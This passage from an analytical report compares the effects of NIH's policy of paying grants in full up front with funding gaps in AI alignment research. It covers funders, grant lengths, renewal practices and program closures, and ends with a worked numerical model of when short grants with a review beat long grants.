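| 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The number of new grants recovers by the fourth year, when the agency has finished paying for the old ones, and the number of labs recovers by the seventh. However, a lab whose renewal comes up in the first three years may close before new grants recover.

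If the agency used only half of its available money for full payment, it would make 2.5 awards in the first year instead of four, a fall of 38%. According to R&D World, Berg estimated a nearly identical fall for NIH, from about 10,000 grants to 6,200. The article calls these active grants, but 10,000 is close to the number of project grants that NIH newly awards or renews in a year.

The actual fall in fiscal 2025 was about half as large, partly because the rule took effect only in June. The number of new and renewed project grants fell from 10,265 to 8,161, although total funding for project grants rose by 3% (NIH). The success rate fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. If NIH had made as many awards as in 2024, the rise in applications would still have lowered the rate to 16.4%, so the fall in awards explains about three fifths of the drop. Full payment explains part of the fall in awards, as NIH says,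 but we can't tell how much from these totals.

New awards stay low in the model's second year, but actual awards recovered late in fiscal 2026. AAMC counts 15,680 new and renewed NIH grants, 2% fewer than in 2024, after a 54% shortfall at the end of March. That count includes fellowships and training grants, so it doesn't show whether R01s recovered. Congress had barred NIH from spending more on paying grants in full up front than it spent in 2025. About 22% of new and renewed project grants were paid this way, compared with 25% in 2025 and 10% in 2024. More than half of these were small two-year exploratory grants, which cost little extra to pay in advance.

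NIH's total number of awards, including yearly payments on existing grants, kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. Part of the drop is due to how awards are counted, since a grant paid in full in 2025 doesn't count as an award in 2026, even though the lab is still spending the money.

Full payment also does nothing about the gap between one grant and the next, because it does not lengthen the term. It protects labs from interruptions during the term, which were rare until the 2025 terminations made them a more serious risk. But paying in advance may not protect labs from terminations, since NIH took back unspent money from canceled grants.

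New investigators fared better than one would expect from this arithmetic. The number of early-stage investigators with new R01-type grants fell from 1,423 in 2024 to 1,144 in 2025, and NIH thinks that paying grants in full up front was probably part of the reason. But the number rose to a record 1,648 in 2026 (NIH), after the agency had made these applicants a priority. A funder can therefore pay more grants in advance and still fund new groups if it favors them over other applicants.

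In 2025, the number of people who won their first large NIH grant more than ten years after their training fell by 33%, the largest drop of any group. The number of winners fell by 23% among established investigators, 23% among at-risk investigators and 20% among early-stage investigators. The October 2026 announcement gave no figures for the first three groups, so it is unclear whether they shared in the recovery or whether the record number of young investigators meant fewer grants for them.

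## Funding gaps in alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI companies employ many alignment researchers. Outside those companies, the work depends mostly on philanthropists, whose project grants usually last two years or less. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to these researchers when a grant lapses or a renewal fails, so the biomedical studies are the best available guide, though some of their findings apply to alignment much better than others.

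### Who pays for alignment research

The figures below show what the main funders outside the AI companies gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. They come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, and many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
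| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million |

By these estimates, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) supplied about three quarters of the money in 2025. In 2026 it would supply a little over half, and the three largest funders together would supply about 90%. The estimates for the other two are rough. Longview's is double what it seems to have moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of its planned $1 billion in giving will go to AI safety. The totals also include policy, security and training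 programs, so alignment research gets only part of them.

There are fewer independent sources of money than funders on the list. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds. Moskovitz is also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons, together with Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the research nonprofit FAR.AI makes grants to academics and independent researchers out of a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. A researcher who replaced a lost Coefficient Giving grant with one from FAR.AI would still depend on the same donors. This dependence may be easing a little, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes that year, over twice as much as before.

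Funding is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Governments provide much less. The largest public program for alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with a coalition of other funders. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the project's total funding as £27 million. The coalition includes AI companies, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the total.

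### How long the grants last

Alignment grants are usually much shorter than R01s, and their terms vary a great deal:

| Program | Grant size | Usual length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call | $50,000 to $5 million | Six months to two years for a single project | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months after the full proposal |
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline, as planned |
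| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | Five months to a year in four featured grants | Median of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023 |

The terms in the first row come from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which had a budget of about $40 million. The terms in the second row come from two UK AISI documents, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the fund, report the response time. The examples of grant length come from a listings site, Granted AI, so they may not be typical.

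Academics sometimes get longer grants. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offered one to three years of funding. Large nonprofits get even better terms. Coefficient Giving recently recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab.

Funding decisions can be very fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, however, so his case may not be typical. The Alignment Project's published timetable appears to have slipped. AISI planned to notify first-round applicants by November 19, 2025, but Capacity's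 *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the first awards on February 20, more than five months after the September deadline. Successful applicants may have heard earlier. AISI had more than 800 applications to review and funded 60, or about 7%.

Public money also comes with conditions that are hard on small groups. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, with one advance payment in exceptional cases. A nonprofit that spends £30,000 a month on salaries therefore needs at least that much before the first payment arrives. If the researcher changes university, the agreement ends. AISI normally expects work to begin about two weeks after signing, which is too soon to hire a postdoc, though applicants can build recruitment into their plans. A team that takes three months to hire has used a quarter of a one-year grant's term.

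### How renewal works

NIH publishes the success rate for competing renewals each year, at least for some institutes. No alignment funder seems to do this, so a group can't use public figures to estimate its chances of renewal. Renewal depends largely on a conversation with the funder.

For groups that the funder already likes, this can work better than a competition. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, including money for computing and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. Epoch AI's new grant is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving also says it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

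A grantee of the Alignment Project who needs more money has to submit a justification, a budget and an impact assessment, and AISI does not guarantee approval. Other researchers depend on finding an open call when their grant ends, and calls are not always open. Coefficient Giving's technical call closed in April 2025, and the foundation described it as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026 with no date for another, because staff wanted to spend more time seeking out projects themselves. That may be a better use of their time, but it leaves a researcher whose grant ends that summer with no deadline to plan around.

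### When the money stopped

The largest sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that had started making grants earlier that year, included AI safety among its main causes. Its staff resigned the same week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had committed to. Grantees who already had their money risked having the bankruptcy estate reclaim it. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees in its own funding areas to apply for help. According to the wiki page *Longtermist Funders*, other funders partially filled the gap.

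For grantees, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 was like a termination, because they lost funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. It was also a system-wide cut, since many groups had to approach the same few remaining funders at once. In principle, it was a good natural experiment, because whether a grantee had been paid in October or was still waiting in November was mostly luck. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups, and the rescue grants and the threat of repayment would complicate the comparison.

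The following year the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) put on hold about 40% of the grants that had met its standard because it was unsure of its future income. One applicant wrote that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologized for the delay. Its median response time had been about a month, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and the applicants who wait longest are the most likely to have taken another job in the meantime.

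Other programs had only one round. In December 2023, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for outside researchers, and took applications until the following February. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A one-off program helps researchers who need money that year, but they cannot renew their grants.

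A similar gap may be opening in the Alignment Project's funding. When AISI announced the first awards, it expected to open the next round in the summer of 2026, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same date. AISI later changed the notice on *The Alignment Project* to say that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A six-month project that began when AISI announced the awards would have ended around August, and its team could not have planned for the change from the original announcement.

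Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in February 2026 while staff were still reviewing proposals on using AI to improve human reasoning. In the program's *Request for Proposals*, it told applicants that reviews would continue but that it would probably fund fewer projects than it had announced. Forecasting is a neighboring field to alignment research, but the case shows that a change of strategy can affect applicants after they submit a proposal, even when the funder's total budget is growing.

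### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 with money left. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that ran it. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund closed because its managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them and because many of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal complications for the Centre.

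The managers tried to avoid a gap. They expect to distribute about three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons. They also moved most pending applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent. The rest of the money, about $1 million, goes to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund, which will typically make grants below $150,000.

Small projects will probably wait longer for funding for a while. EA Funds has not promised a response time and expects the first few months to be slow. Lightcone Commons took applications for its first round until August 23 and planned to announce its recommendations on October 23. It aims to run a round about every three months. If later rounds take as long, applicants will wait about two to five months, and some of the old fund's grants lasted only five months.

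According to EA Funds, the delay matters for grants of $25,000 because large funders rarely make grants that small, so applicants have few other places to go. Applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that they think is less important. This is EA Funds' own impression of its applicants, and it was trying to raise money at the time, but it fits what Bol and colleagues found about applicants who narrowly missed a grant and never applied for the next one.

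Some groups have needed money to get from one grant to the next. Manifund, a platform where individual donors and appointed grantmakers fund projects publicly, lists two grants for "bridge funding" to Lyptus Research in April 2026, totaling $150,000. It also lists $100,000 for an appeal titled "Keep Apart Research Going". These entries show that the groups were short of money, but not how many people they lost or whether the money arrived in time. No public count exists of the organizations that shrank or closed.

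### What happened to grantees

Funders mostly look back at the grants that worked. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes several early successes, including a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Resolution then received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that its share of Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million if the grant had been an investment.

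That calculation measures how much later funders were willing to give, which may not reflect how useful the research was. Manifund also picked the examples after they had succeeded, so they can't show how often such grants succeed.

Two of Manifund's stories suggest how small grants help. Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 in 2023 to work for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. He founded a research organization a year later. Joseph Bloom, who had spent six months as an independent researcher, received $25,000 for another six. He now leads AISI's work on model transparency. Both men might have done well without the money, but the grants were so small that even a modest chance of keeping someone in the field would probably justify them.

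AI companies' programs have somewhat better data. In Anthropic's fellowship, people spend four months on a safety project, usually aiming for a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Short projects can therefore produce papers, but Anthropic doesn't report what rejected applicants went on to do, so it is unclear how many of these papers the fellowship caused.

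A better study would include everyone who applied. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, and in two years AISI could ask all 101 teams what they had published and who still worked on alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 hold created something close to a funding cutoff, because it separated grants that managers rated slightly higher from those rated slightly lower. Either comparison would involve too few people to detect anything but a large effect, though a large effect on staff losses is plausible.

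### Which biomedical findings carry over

A second R01 largely protected the staff of biomedical labs from delays. An independent alignment researcher on a six-month stipend usually has no second grant or university to cover a gap. Short terms also make gaps more frequent. If a fifth of alignment renewals came late, as with R01s, a group that renewed its only grant every year would have a lapse about once in five years, while a lab with a five-year R01 would have one about once in 25. Organizations with three-year commitments are less exposed, although they may still depend heavily on one funder.

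Replacement grants probably limited the harm to scientists who narrowly missed an R01. They should be harder to find in alignment, which has far fewer funders, some of whom share donors. The field's growth makes finding them easier. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A good team that one funder turns down in 2026 probably has a better chance elsewhere than it would have had in 2023. But if funders have enough money and too few evaluators, the typical problem is a slow answer, and a team can run out of money while a funder that would support it is still reading its proposal.

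Funding could also fall for many grantees at once. Much of the expected increase would come from people who have become rich through AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate that this wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropy, across all causes. FTX's grantees lost their money because one company failed. If AI companies lost much of their value, several donors would have less to give at the same time, so having a second funder would offer little protection.

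In biomedical labs, delays mainly hurt the staff. Alignment researchers who can write software and train models can probably find another job quickly, often for more money. A gap should therefore harm them less than it did biomedical postdocs, but harm the project more, since they have less reason to wait and a small team may not be able to replace them. Whether alignment research as a whole loses depends on the new job. Someone who joins a company's safety team, or AISI as Bloom did, has left independent research but not the field.

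Alignment groups have little equipment to lose in a funding gap. They don't keep animals alive between grants, and they can store code and data for almost nothing. This should make a gap less harmful to them than to biomedical labs, though by less than one might expect, because biomedical labs also spend most of their money on people. Computing is the main exception, because alignment groups typically rent it and have to stop their experiments when the money runs out.

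The speed of alignment research has mixed effects on groups that lose a grant. If a project takes four months, the group is unlikely to abandon years of half-finished research, and it can show results to the next funder sooner. But a three-month gap is 5% of a five-year grant and half of a six-month one. New models also come out while the group waits. In its call, Open Philanthropy expected developers to break the record for the most capable AI system several times in 2025, at intervals of weeks or months. A study of one model's behavior may still matter a few months later, but reviewers are more likely to ask whether it applies to the new models.

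Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than the same money two years later, because AI systems capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years and organizations need time to hire and plan. If that is right, a month of delay harms alignment research more than it harms most fields. Biomedical studies can't settle this because they compare labs with one another and provide little evidence about deadlines for a field as a whole.

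AI agents are also starting to do some of the research, mainly by writing code and running experiments. They could reduce the harm from a funding gap, because one remaining researcher might keep a project going that once needed three. They could also increase the harm, because agents cost money to run and a group without a grant may lose them as well as its staff. Losing a remaining researcher would also do more damage, because if one person directs the agents on four experiments, all four stop when that person leaves. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

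A funding gap probably does less damage to alignment researchers' careers than to biomedical postdocs', but more damage to the projects they leave behind. This is a judgment based mainly on two differences, alignment researchers' company job offers and their dependence on a single grant. The size of the effect is unknown. Tham and colleagues found a 3-point rise in people without US earnings, but this would be a particularly poor estimate here because it measures the outcome that company jobs make least likely.

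### When a review after one year is worth it

An invented example shows when the chance to stop weak projects early outweighs the cost of more frequent renewals.

A funder supports ten projects that cost the same amount. Six are good, and each produces research worth 1 per month. The other four are weak and produce v per month, where v is somewhere between 0 and 1. The funder can't tell them apart at the start. If it gives all ten a 24-month grant, the total is

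$$6 \times 24 + 4 \times 24v = 144 + 96v$$

Alternatively, the funder can give 12-month grants and then review them, renewing the good projects and stopping the weak ones. Each team loses two paid months to writing the renewal application and worrying about the answer, so it does ten months of useful work in the first year. In that year, the six good projects produce 60 and the weak ones produce 40v.

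Each renewed project has a 20% chance of losing a key person because of the uncertainty, which costs it four months of work. That is an average of 0.8 months per project, leaving 11.2 months in the second year, or 67.2 for all six. The money freed from the four weak projects goes to new ones that also produce 1 per month, which adds 4 × 12 = 48. The total is

$$60 + 67.2 + 40v + 48 = 127.2 + 40v + 48$$

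The two totals are equal when v is about 0.56. If the weak projects are less productive than that relative to the good ones, the funder should choose short grants with a review. At v = 0.3, for example, the short grants produce 187 and the long ones 173. At v = 0.8, the short grants produce 207 and the long ones 221.

If the funder asks for a short report, decides well before the money runs out and tells everyone at once, each team loses half a month instead of two, and nobody leaves. The good projects produce 6 × 11.5 + 72 = 141, the weak ones produce 46v, and the freed money still adds 48. The review is now worthwhile if v is below 0.9.

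Most of the harm from short grants in this example therefore comes from the waiting. In the slow version, the six good projects lose a total of 16.8 months of work. If the review itself takes half a month per team, it accounts for 3 of those months and the late decision for the other 13.8. Lateness both wastes time and causes departures, and the lost time matters more. Preventing the departures alone raises the break-even from 0.56 to 0.64, while cutting the lost time from two months to half a month raises it to 0.80 even if people still leave.

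### What the result depends on

The lost months and the departure rate are guesses, and so are several other numbers that matter at least as much. Each row below changes one assumption in the slow version:

| Assumption | Review pays if v is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.56 |
| The review wrongly stops one good project and keeps one weak one | 0.45 |
| Freed money goes to projects no better than the original ten on average | 0.33 |
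| Only two of the ten projects are weak | 0.06 |
| Freed money finds no new project | Never |

When a review can be worthwhile at all, its value depends most on how many projects are weak. If only two in ten are weak, eight good teams have to go through the review so that the funder can stop the other two, which is worthwhile only if those two produce almost nothing. A funder that chooses its grantees carefully should therefore be more willing to give long grants. EA Funds, an early-stage funder, expects most of its grants to produce little or nothing, so checking after a few months makes more sense for it, provided that it can decide quickly.

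The last row is the most relevant to alignment in 2026. The example assumes that the funder can immediately put the freed money into a new project. But EA Funds thinks the field is short of organizations able to use the money that is coming, and Coefficient Giving thinks it is short of people. If so, stopping a weak project may only leave more money unspent. The funder can still use that money later, but the example counts only research done within the 24 months. On that measure, even a fast review wouldn't be worthwhile if there were nothing new to fund.

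The example also ignores some effects that would favor longer grants. Good teams might avoid risky projects that won't show results within a year, or might not apply again after a refusal. Hiring for the replacement projects would take time, but the example assumes they work at full speed from the first day. Other omitted effects would favor shorter grants. A review can improve a project that the funder decides to keep, and a team that knows about the review may work harder. None of these effects has a reliable estimate for alignment research, and adding more guesses would make the break-even look more precise than it is.
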